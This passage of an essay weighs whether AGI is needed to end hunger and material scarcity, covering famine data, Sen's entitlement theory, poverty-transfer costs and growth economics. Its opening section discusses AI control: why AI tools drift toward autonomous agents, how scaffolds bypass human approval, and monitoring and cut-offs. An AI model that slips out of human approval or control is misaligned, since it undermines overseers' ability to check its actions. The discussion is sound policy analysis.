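Tool AI can replace AGI only if people are content to use it as a tool. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would score best by some measure, but a tool shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries out the action.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents, partly for the commercial reason that customers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Requiring a person to approve each action also slows everything down. If human checks account for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed, and a rival with no human checks will win. People may also stop adding anything useful. For some years,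 a chess player working with a computer beat a computer alone, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided such games.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. An AI that can choose its own data and experiments will learn more from less data. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers who check the results as they come in can often stop much sooner than those who must finish a fixed plan. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it can do everything a tool can do and more. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan will probably put the AI itself to work, since the AI is the most effective resource its owner has.

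Events have so far supported the commercial argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Several readers of Gwern's essay thought it proved less than it claimed. One who worked in high-frequency trading replied that trading programs are among the most autonomous AIs in use, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do. An AI that chooses its own training examples is also very different from one that runs a company. Another reader argued that the best way to turn computing power into intelligence was to train huge models to predict fixed data, so agents would depend on these tools for most of their thinking. This argument has weakened since 2024, as companies have greatly improved models'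 mathematics and programming by training them through trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage reckless autonomy, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Waymo's safer cars are still agents that drive themselves, so the case shows that a market can reward safety without keeping AI a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that having a person approve every decision rarely works, since either the person approves decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor takes the business. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

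How far Gwern's argument applies to the four problems depends on how fast people have to act. In trading, a human who takes one second to approve a decision is far too slow. In a ten-year drug project, scientists could spend ten weeks reviewing the AI's proposals and add only about 2% to the project's length. Human control is much more practical in medicine than in trading, though a company might still drop it to save on salaries. War is much more like trading. Gwern describes the American armed forces struggling to find enough people to supervise their drones and moving towards weapons that choose their own targets. A country that kept its AI as a tool could be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

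Aguirre wants governments to set and enforce limits on AI, rather than leaving this to the market. Gwern's argument helps explain why governments would have to. Gwern accepts that regulation can slow or stop the spread of AI agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

### Do enough tools add up to AGI?

Critics also argue that the tool camp would end up building AGI under another name. A company might have separate systems for law, chemistry, programming and planning, plus an agent that decides which one to use. Each part would be a tool, but together they could do nearly all intellectual work. In the same discussion of whether AI is "normal", a participant imagined chief executives handing many of their decisions to a large number of fairly narrow systems, so that AI as a whole might run the company even though no single system did.

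Keep The Future Human partly accepts this. Aguirre recommends combining AI with ordinary software in systems that people can monitor, and says that only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. Such a system could well qualify as AGI. He defends it on the grounds that a person would direct it. People could inspect each part, replace any that went wrong and reject any step they disliked, which would be much harder with a single system that planned and acted by itself.

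The trouble is that the person is easy to replace. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, another forum post, suggests that tools may well be components of a safe AGI, but that anyone who had one could probably build a dangerous agent with the same methods. Often the only addition is a scaffold, ordinary software that gives a model memory, access to other programs and a way to hand out tasks. In May 2026, Google said that a few dozen AI agents working together in a scaffold had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that nobody outside Google could check the claim, because the company had released neither the code nor the records of the run. They still counted it as further evidence that teams of agents can work for a long time without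 getting stuck.

Whether a system is a tool therefore depends largely on what its owners allow it to do, which they can quickly change. Aguirre's limits on computing power would not prevent this if the separate parts were already good enough. Someone would have to monitor how the systems were used in every country that had them. If the combined tools can match skilled humans at nearly everything, Aguirre's claim is also narrower than "we don't need AGI" suggests. He may be right that the world can do without AI that acts on its own authority, but it may still need AI as capable as AGI for the hardest discoveries.

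## Hunger: food supply, access and war

Ending hunger depends less on undiscovered technology than ending aging does. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, and relief agencies know how to stop a famine. Even so, about 645 million people eat too little, and famines occurred in Gaza and Sudan in 2025. How AGI could help hungry people depends on why food doesn't reach them. Most are too poor to buy enough, but in the worst crises the cause is usually war.

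### How many people go hungry

The UN's main measure of hunger is undernourishment, a lasting shortage of calories. Five UN agencies estimate it each year in *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World*. The 2026 edition estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8% of humanity, were undernourished in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). Africa, with 309 million, overtook Asia, with 292 million, for the first time. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero* (2026), the chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gave a range of 608 to 696 million and said the total was still about 50 million higher than in 2015.

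The number of undernourished people has fallen by about 14 million a year since 2022. At that pace, undernourishment would end around 2070. The FAO's simulation projects a faster decline, to between 510 and 520 million people in 2030, but it leaves out the effects of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that disrupts weather worldwide.

Acute food insecurity is a lack of food severe enough to threaten people's lives or livelihoods. Analysts grade it on a five-step scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), and count everyone in the top three steps: crisis, emergency and catastrophe. Food Security Portal's *Recurring shocks and persistent structural vulnerabilities are making food crises more protracted* (2026) cites the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, which counts 266 million such people in 47 countries and territories in 2025. About 1.4 million of them were in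 catastrophe, compared with about 155,000 in 2016, according to Food Security Cluster's *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises* (2026). Many of the 266 million are also undernourished, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

The true number of acutely hungry people is probably higher than the reported total. That total fell from 2024 to 2025, but WFP USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes most of the fall to missing data. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable figures for 2025. Three of them, including Ethiopia, together had more than 27 million acutely hungry people in 2024.

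Famine has a much stricter definition. At least 20% of households must have almost no food, at least 30% of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people must be dying each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the emergence of two famines in one year unprecedented.

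### Is there enough food?

To measure a country's food supply, the FAO adds imports to the harvest, subtracts exports, animal feed, seed and losses on the way to market, and divides the rest by the population. The world had 2,985 kilocalories per person per day in 2022, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2022* (2024). People need roughly 2,350 on average, though individual needs vary with age, sex, size and activity. The supply exceeds the average need by more than a quarter, but shops and households waste some of it.

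The shortfall is small by comparison. Suppose each of the 645 million undernourished people lacks 500 kilocalories a day, which is probably an overestimate. Together they would lack about 320 billion kilocalories a day, or 1.3% of the world's supply. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories, so 34 million tonnes a year would fill the gap, out of a world cereal harvest of nearly 3 billion tonnes. At $300 a tonne, the grain would cost about $10 billion a year, excluding transport.

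Local food supply still matters despite a world surplus. The FAO estimates the number of undernourished people in each country from the average calories available per person, how unequally people eat, and the minimum they need. It defines that minimum as enough energy for a lightly active person at the lowest acceptable weight for their height (Our World in Data, 2025). It then assumes that intake follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve stretched to the right) and calculates the share of people below the minimum.

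If a country has 2,300 kilocalories per person a day, a minimum requirement of 1,800 and a standard deviation in intake of 30% of the average, the formula gives 25% undernourished, even though the average person has enough. With 10% more food and the same relative inequality, the share falls to 16%. So more food can help a great deal where supply is low, as in much of Africa. The continent had 2,573 kilocalories per person a day in 2021, the least of any region in FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2021* (2023). The extra food could come from imports as well as better harvests, but it reaches poor households only if they can grow it, afford it or get it as aid.

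### Sen's theory of entitlements

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve even when food is available. He called what a person owns their endowment, which includes land, tools, savings and the ability to work. People turn their endowments into other goods by farming, trading or working for wages, and some can also claim state benefits. A person's entitlement is all the combinations of goods they could legally obtain in these ways. If none of those combinations includes enough food, the person starves unless someone gives them food.

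In symbols, let *x* be the endowment, *E*(*x*) the set of combinations of goods that the person can obtain with it, and *F* the set of combinations that include enough food. The person faces starvation when *E*(*x*) and *F* share no members. This can happen because *x* shrinks, for example when drought kills a herder's animals, or because *E* changes, so the person can obtain less with the same endowment. A labourer who is as strong as last year will go hungry if the price of rice triples and wages don't, even after a normal harvest.

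Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about 3 million people. By his figures, the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. But military spending had pushed up prices, Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, and traders and worried buyers were hoarding. In Calcutta the wholesale price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. A labourer whose pay rose by a quarter over those months could buy less than half as much rice as before. Farm labourers, fishermen and rural craftsmen died in huge numbers, while many workers in Calcutta could buy subsidised food.

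Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued that the crop statistics were unreliable, and Mark Tauger pointed to a fungal disease that destroyed much of the rice crop in late 1942. If they are right, disease-resistant rice might have saved many lives. Imports could have saved many too, but the British government sent far less grain than its officials in India requested.

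Another objection is that entitlements cover only what people can get legally, so the theory doesn't explain the effects of looting and sieges well, as Sen acknowledged. It also explains little about how people respond to hunger. In Darfur in the 1980s, many families ate less than they could have, because selling their animals or eating their seed would have ruined them later.

Sen later claimed that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. Leaders who face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent one, and journalists and opposition parties warn them early. He contrasted independent India, which had avoided major famines, with China, where tens of millions died between 1958 and 1961 while officials reported false harvest figures and nobody could openly criticise the policy. Critics cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected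 governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises weren't famines or that the countries weren't fully functioning democracies, but such replies make the claim hard to test. Sen also stressed that democracy had done much less to reduce everyday undernourishment, which has remained common in India.

### Famine as an act of war

Alex de Waal, a researcher on famine and conflict at Tufts University, puts more weight on deliberate action. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), he treats starving as something people do to others. Armies besiege towns, destroy crops and block aid, and governments continue policies they know are starving people. Deaths in great famines fell after about 1980 to less than a tenth of their earlier rate. Political decisions had done much to bring about this decline, and de Waal warned that they could also reverse it.

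If he is right, famines should appear where armed groups keep food out and ease when they let it in, without any change in farming. Events in Sudan and Gaza largely fit. In September 2025 the IPC found famine in two besieged Sudanese towns, Kadugli and El Fasher, the latter under siege by the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Conditions looked similar in Dilling, also besieged, but IPC's *Sudan* (2025) had too little data to classify it. The National's *UN warns of worsening hunger in Middle East* (2026) reports that hunger in Gaza eased when more aid entered after the October 2025 ceasefire. The number of people facing catastrophic hunger worldwide had fallen by mid-2026, which Food Security Portal's *Global Report on Food Crises* (2026) attributes to less fighting and more aid getting through in a few parts of Sudan and Gaza.

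The evidence from Gaza is clearer than that from El Fasher. The Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher in October 2025, killed many residents and drove out most of the others, which left far fewer people there to go hungry.

Weather also contributes to hunger. By October 2026 drought covered more than half of Sudan, and the rains came too late to save most cereal crops, according to UN News' *Sudan*. In two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished, above the threshold for famine. But the war made it much harder to replace the lost harvest. In the Kordofan region, there had been more than 170 air strikes, lootings or clashes at markets that year, and attackers fired on two aid trucks in two days. De Waal's theory explains why a drought turns into a famine better than it explains why the crops failed.

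### What ending hunger would cost

The best-known estimate comes from Ceres2030, a project of Cornell University and two research institutes. In 2020 it concluded that ending hunger by 2030 would take an extra $33 billion a year, $14 billion of it from donors and $19 billion from the affected countries. The researchers reviewed the evidence on which programmes work, then used a model of the world economy to look for the cheapest mix of 14 kinds of spending that met their goals. The spending included cash benefits, advice for farmers and better crop storage.

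"Ending" hunger here meant reducing undernourishment to 3% or less. If every country stopped at exactly 3%, about 250 million people would still be undernourished. But the same money was also meant to double small farmers' incomes and keep farming's greenhouse gas emissions within limits, so reducing hunger alone might have cost less.

Bezawit Chichaibelu and colleagues (2021) instead compared 24 measures by their cost for each person lifted out of hunger. They estimated that helping roughly 840 to 910 million people would cost $39 billion to $50 billion a year until 2030. Later estimates are mostly higher. In late 2025 the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), the largest food-aid agency, used a figure of $93 billion a year. All of these estimates hold only if people can spend the money where it's needed, and none includes the cost of ending a war.

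Food aid falls far short of even the lower figures. WFP wants $12.15 billion to help 91 million people in 2027, down from the 103 million it planned to help in 2026, according to its summary on allAfrica (2026). It plans to help fewer people because it expects too little money, even though the need remains high. At the 2027 budget's rate of about $134 per person, helping all 266 million acutely hungry people would cost about $36 billion, and probably more, since the people WFP misses are often harder to reach. Food and nutrition aid to Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, according to FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026).

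### What aid and existing AI can do

Food aid works when it arrives, though food parcels aren't always the best way to provide it. Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) studied a World Food Programme project in northern Ecuador that randomly assigned 145 groups of households to receive either nothing or $40 a month in food, food vouchers or cash for six months. On average, the aid raised the value of the food people ate by about 13% and their calories by about 10%. Food parcels raised calories most, while vouchers improved dietary variety most. But each parcel cost about $11.50 to deliver, compared with about $3 for a cash payment, so the same budget could help more families with cash. That advantage holds only where shops have food to sell. In a besieged town, extra cash would mainly push up prices.

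Forecasts can make cash aid more useful. In July 2020, WFP used flood forecasts to send about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared recipients with similar families who missed the payment for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

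During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government, which had no complete register of poor households, used machine learning to decide who should get cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) helped to build a system that used satellite images to find the poorest districts. A second model, trained on phone surveys, then estimated how poor people were from their patterns of calls, texts and other mobile phone use. The system wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which selected whole areas. It left out 9% to 35% more than a complete register would have, and it could not find people without phones.

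In a later randomised trial of the same programme, surveys showed that recipients had better access to food, but Aiken and her colleagues couldn't detect the improvement from phone records alone. The AI was useful for finding poor people quickly, but researchers still needed surveys to learn whether those people were eating better.

### What AGI could add

The best reason to expect a lot from AGI is the success of the first Green Revolution, which Amodei hopes AI can repeat. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that the Green Revolution's high-yielding crop varieties alone raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have left income per person there 17% lower in 2010. If AGI brought a similar advance forward by ten years, the benefit could be just as large.

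AGI might, for instance, design cereals that take nitrogen from the air, as beans do with the help of bacteria. Scientists have pursued this for decades without success. Such crops would greatly help farmers who can't afford or obtain fertiliser. *UN Warns Hunger Will Deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that war was still stopping most fertiliser shipments from the Gulf in November 2026. Breeders would still have to wait for the plants to grow, and farmers would have to trust the seed. Many African farmers could produce far more with the crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation that other farmers already use.

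When farm prices fall, shop prices fall by a smaller percentage. According to UN News, processing, transport and wholesale make up 70% to 75% of what consumers pay for food. If AGI halved the farm price, the shop price would fall by about 12% to 15% unless those other costs fell too. The gain would be larger for families who eat what they grow, and for buyers of staples such as maize that need little processing.

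AGI could also reduce the damage from bad weather with hardier crops and earlier warnings. El Niño could push another 49 million people into acute food insecurity by the end of 2027, according to The National. Narrow AI already does some of this work. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts based on AI models to about 38 million farmers. WFP and the FAO have a plan to protect 9 million people in 22 countries before the worst effects of El Niño. Many others lack the money to act on forecasts more often than they lack forecasts.

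Better logistics would let WFP help more people with the same budget. If AGI cut WFP's cost per person by a fifth, the $12.15 billion it wants for 2027 would help about 114 million people instead of 91 million. The extra 23 million are about 9% of the acutely hungry. If aid to the five countries above returned to its 2022 level, it would provide another $3.1 billion a year, enough to help roughly the same number of extra people at WFP's current average cost.

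The 2025 figures below give a rough idea of which hungry people AGI could help. The last three rows cover acute food insecurity and overlap with the first row.

| Main cause | People affected | What AGI could improve | What would still limit progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting poverty | Most of the 645 million undernourished | Yields, farm incomes, food prices | Land, roads, credit, access to new technology |
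| Extreme weather | 87.5 million (33% of the acutely hungry) | Hardier crops, forecasts, early payments | Money to act on warnings |
| Economic shocks | 29.8 million (11%) | Cheaper food, economic advice | Debt, prices, government decisions |
| Conflict | 147.4 million (55%) | Aid delivery where armed groups permit it | Sieges, looting, attacks on aid workers |

These shares are approximate because the *Global Report on Food Crises* assigns each country a single main cause. It counts everyone acutely hungry in Nigeria under one cause, for example, whether they fled an attack or lost a crop. Even so, the figures show that war is the main cause of the worst food emergencies, including famine, but accounts for a much smaller part of hunger as a whole. If all 147.4 million people in the conflict row were undernourished, about 500 million undernourished people would still be outside that group.

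For those 500 million, AGI isn't strictly necessary, since many countries have nearly eliminated undernourishment without it. But one can reasonably argue that they need it in practice, because donors and governments have not paid for the known remedies. AGI might make food so cheap, or poor farmers so productive, that families would no longer depend on that funding. This argument is much weaker for people whom armed groups deliberately cut off. The FAO's deputy head, Beth Bechdol, said that the main obstacles to reaching hungry people in Yemen were political rather than geographic. The Houthi movement, which controls the capital, was holding 73 UN staff at the time, Fahmy reports, and a better delivery plan would not have freed them.

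## Material scarcity: meeting basic needs and going beyond them

Most hungry people outside war zones go hungry because they are poor, so ending poverty would end much of the world's hunger. Whether ending scarcity requires AGI depends on how much of it one hopes to end. The world already produces enough to meet everyone's basic needs, and doing so would cost a small share of world income. Post-scarcity, in which machines do almost all the work, is a far more ambitious goal.

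### The price of ending extreme poverty

The World Bank used to count people as extremely poor if they lived on less than $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. Their share of the world's population fell from about 41% in 1981 to 8% in 2024, as economies grew. If governments could find every remaining poor household and pay it exactly enough to reach that line, the payments would cost about 0.08% of world output a year. But governments don't know who those households are, because household surveys usually reach fewer than one person in 10,000.

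In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock and three colleagues estimate the cost using only information that governments could realistically collect. They used surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. For each country, they trained a model on 60% of the households to predict living standards from things an official could check, such as building materials. They then tested the resulting payments on the other 40%.

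The method deliberately overpays most people so that it misses few. Suppose that among families with earth floors and many children, all but the poorest 2% live on at least $1.20 per person a day. The programme would pay everyone in that group 95 cents a day, which lifts all but that 2% to $2.15. In general, a household with characteristics *x* receives

*t*(*x*) = max(0, *c* − *q*(*x*))

where *c* is the poverty line and *q*(*x*) is the level of consumption that all but a small, fixed share of similar households exceed. Choosing a smaller share leaves fewer people in poverty but costs more.

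Reducing extreme poverty from 13% to 1% in each of the 34 countries would cost $211 billion a year. Extending the estimate to a 1% rate worldwide gives $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output. An earlier version by Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), based on only 23 countries, came to roughly 0.3%, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of countries. Rich countries gave $223 billion in foreign aid in 2023 and have cut it sharply since. The world spends about eight times the estimated cost on alcoholic drinks.

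Even at that price, about 80 million people would remain extremely poor. Reaching all of them would mean paying nearly everyone, and a universal payment of $2.15 a day would cost about five times as much as the targeted programme. The $2.15 poverty line is also very low. Using the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day, at 2021 prices, raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64%, to $347 billion.

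### Could poor countries run such a programme?

About three-quarters of the money would not help close the gap between poor people and the poverty line, because it would go to people above the line or lift poor people past it. Simpler programmes waste more. Paying one fixed amount to everyone who qualifies in a country would raise the cost by 39%, and choosing recipients only by region would raise it by 45%. In Togo, replacing household questionnaires with satellite images raised the cost by 18%. The estimate also doesn't account for people who may hide possessions or delay repairing a roof if they learn that a better house would lose them the payment.

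The programme looks cheap to run. Registering a household typically costs $1 to $3, and banks or other payment providers charge at most about 3%. But many of these figures come from countries such as Brazil and India, whose governments already run large payment systems. The 34 countries also include Sudan and Yemen, where the researchers had to use surveys from 2009 and 2014. War has since displaced millions of people in both countries, so a family's old address or roof is a poor guide to how it lives now. The researchers acknowledge that countries without identity or payment systems may need larger investments first.

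Many of these governments also couldn't pay for the programme themselves. In the average country in the sample, it would cost 16% of national output, more than twice the aid the country receives. Faster growth would help, but Fabre (2024) calculated in *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* that even 7% annual growth from 2022 would leave 3% of humanity extremely poor in 2030 unless inequality fell. Fabre also cites research finding that countries with income per head below about $2,000 a year couldn't end extreme poverty even by taxing their better-off citizens at 50%. Foreign money would have to cover much of the cost, and large inflows can push up a country's currency and make its exports harder to sell.

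Donors would have to pay every year, which would make recipients dependent on politics in other countries. An endowment could reduce that risk, but at a 4% return it would need about $7.6 trillion to produce $304 billion a year. Most of the evidence is against critics' worry that payments discourage work. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2017) re-analysed seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic fall in work. In another large experiment, in rural Kenya, each dollar given to villages expanded the local economy by about $2.50. If recipients invest some of the money, the yearly bill should fall, though nobody knows how quickly.

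None of these objections involves a missing discovery. AGI could help governments find poor households, but even perfect information would only cut the cost in the 34 countries from $211 billion to about $52 billion. AGI could also make donors richer, but rich countries can already afford the global programme. If AGI tripled world output, the programme's cost would fall from 0.28% of output to about 0.09%.

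### Energy for a decent life

A person with $3.50 a day lives above both of the World Bank's extreme poverty lines but may have no clean water, refrigerator or safe stove. Researchers therefore also study "decent living standards", a list of material needs that includes housing, food, sanitation, health care, schooling and transport. They work out how much energy it would take to meet these needs for everyone.

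The calculation multiplies the amount of each good by the energy needed to supply it and adds up the results. For example, producing and delivering food takes about 3 kilojoules for each kilocalorie eaten. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, that comes to 2.3 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year. The estimates below cover final energy, meaning the fuel and electricity that reach users.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Energy per person a year |
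|---|---|---|
| Millward-Hopkins, lowest case | Best technology and strictly limited consumption in 2050 | 15 GJ |
| Millward-Hopkins, highest case | Higher consumption and less advanced technology in 2050 | 40 GJ |
| Kikstra, 2021 | Present technology, with more public transport in some regions | 17 GJ |
| Kikstra, 2025 | Each country's present way of supplying services | 22 GJ on average |

The world uses about 50 GJ per person, more than any of these estimates. The lowest comes from *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues. Meeting it would require replacing the world's housing with highly efficient homes, and four people would share 60 square metres and one laptop. Most people in rich countries would consider that a large sacrifice, so the estimate is better evidence about basic needs than about what voters would accept.

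Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, also estimated that building the missing homes, railways and other infrastructure by 2040 would take less than three-quarters of the energy the world uses in one year. About half of the total would go to replacing poor housing. But total energy use in the typical sub-Saharan African country had been nearly flat for two decades. Even if it grew in line with the economy, many countries there would still fall short in 2050.

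*Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimated that more than 5 billion people use less energy in homes, schools and clinics than decent living requires. It also modelled futures with much less inequality and more efficient services, in which that number falls by at least 90% by 2040. About two-thirds of the energy in those futures is used for consumption beyond basic needs. Inequality matters because people who are already comfortable may use most of any extra energy. Millward-Hopkins found that this effect could double the energy needed for everyone to live decently (*Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*).

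Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies of this kind in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* and concluded that meeting everyone's basic needs would take less energy than people already use beyond those needs. This supports the view that the world has the physical means to meet them. But someone would still have to finance, build and maintain a power station in Niger, for example. AGI might make the station cheaper to design, and robots might make it cheaper to build, but many countries have built reliable power systems without either.

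### Why growth didn't end work

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off within a century. He thought that if they avoided major wars and rapid population growth, they could then meet their basic needs so easily that they would need to work only 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about income, which has risen four- to sixfold per person in Britain and the United States. But American workers still average about 35 hours a week, and Germans about 26.

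One reason is that people used much of the gain to buy more. An American today could earn the average income of 1930 in about seven hours a week, but few would want to live on it. They would have to give up most of modern medicine, and probably couldn't find a legal home as small and basic as many homes were in 1930. Employers also rarely offer good jobs that take only seven hours a week.

Another reason is that productivity rose much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Factories need far fewer workers to make a shirt or a radio than they did in 1930, but a nurse can't wash ten times as many patients in an hour. Nurses' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or nurses will leave for other jobs. As a result, care and teaching have become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and they employ a growing share of workers. The economist William Baumol described this effect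 in the 1960s.

Keynes also recognised that some wants have no limit because people want to be better off than others. He expected such wants to matter less once everyone had enough, which was probably too hopeful.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Baumol's point suggests why abundance might require general AI. Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks. Machines make workers *A* times more productive at a share *s* of the tasks, and the rest stay as slow as before. If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, output compared with its starting level is

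*Y* = 1/(*s*/*A* + 1 − *s*)

The denominator is the labour still needed to produce one unit of output. Improved tasks need *s*/*A* and the others need 1 − *s*. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. As explained earlier, the same law limits how much AI could speed up a drug project.

| Share of tasks improved | Output if *A* = 10 | Output if *A* = 100 | Output if *A* has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
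| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

If machines do half the tasks for free, all the workers can move to the other half and output doubles. Making the machines better at the tasks they already do won't raise output further, because people are already spending all their time on the tasks that machines can't do. Raising the share of automated tasks from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output from 10 to 100 times its original level, and automating the last 1% removes the limit.

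The best argument that abundance requires general AI is that work includes a huge number of odd jobs, such as finding out why one particular basement floods or calming a frightened patient. Narrow AI can take over tasks that are common enough for someone to build a tool for them, but a separate tool for each odd job might never be worth building. A general system could learn these jobs as they came up.

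The argument depends on assuming fixed proportions, but people can often replace a slow task with something else. They listen to recordings when they can't afford live musicians, and a builder can switch to factory-made walls when bricklayers are scarce. If substitution were somewhat easier, so that people always spent the same share of their income on each task, the formula would become *Y* = *A*ˢ. Making half the tasks 10,000 times more productive would then multiply output by 100, compared with 2 under fixed proportions. Real economies probably lie between these cases, and narrow AI can achieve more where substitution is easier.

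A tenfold rise in output would also be enough for most ideas of abundance. World output is about $13,000 per person a year, so automating 90% of tasks could in principle give everyone $130,000 a year. People could take the gain as free time instead. To cut a 40-hour week to 15 hours at today's output, machines would have to do about 63% of the tasks. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise output tenfold if it could be kept up, but that would take about 116 years. Generality is therefore strictly necessary only for abundance without limit or without human work, and AGI alone might not be enough even for that. If 40% of tasks are physical and AGI can't do them, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its present level. Going beyond that would also require good, cheap robots.

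### How fast could output grow?

Economists disagree widely about how AI would affect growth, largely because they make different assumptions about how much work it can do. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the case for very fast growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Today a company can buy more machines, but eventually it runs out of people to operate them. If AI could do the work of people, owners could reinvest their profits in more AI workers as well as more machines. For example, if fully automated factories produced output worth as much as the factories themselves every year, and their owners reinvested 30% of it while 10% of the equipment wore out, the economy would grow by 20% a year. AI could also do the research to improve the machines, which would speed up growth further.

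Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that economic growth could become about ten times as fast as it is now if AI can replace human labour across the economy. They warn against high confidence because regulation or physical bottlenecks might prevent it.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, lets users explore the same process. Investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes the costs of expanding quickly. Users can change its assumptions, including those about automation, and see what follows, but the results can't show that the assumptions are true.

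Daron Acemoglu reached a very different answer in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, and that it would cut the total cost of those tasks by around 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. But he took the savings from early studies of chatbots and similar tools. AI agents can now do much longer pieces of work, so his share of tasks may prove far too low. He also wasn't estimating the effects of AGI.

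Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to a summary of their talk (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). The March 2026 draft of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimates that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the level of individual tasks. Automation raises growth by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines, but the tasks still left to people are "weak links" that hold back the rest.

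Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American output, so if every product needed it in fixed proportions, an infinite amount of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

How soon AI accelerates growth matters a great deal. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from Jones and Tonetti in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might become noticeable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double output about every six years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that even this scenario automates work too slowly, and predicts growth of at least 30%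 a year by then. The history of computers supports Jones and Tonetti's caution, since computers became vastly cheaper without causing explosive growth. But no earlier machine could learn nearly any job, so history is a weaker guide to AGI's effects.

### What machines can't make more of

Positional goods, such as rank, would stay scarce even if machines did all the work. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Even if factories made a car for everyone, only some students could be at the top of their class. If half of all applicants have a university degree, employers may start asking for a second one, and students then spend more years studying for the same chance of getting a job. Hirsch also included goods that crowding spoils, such as a quiet house near a city, which stops being quiet once enough people move there.

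Land is partly a positional good. Machines could build taller towers and faster trains, which would let more people live within reach of a city centre, but they couldn't give everyone a house on the same bay. Suppose 1,000 families want the 100 houses there, and everyone's income rises tenfold. The same 100 families will probably end up with the houses, at about ten times the price. The other 900 will be able to buy almost anything else, but still not a house on the bay.

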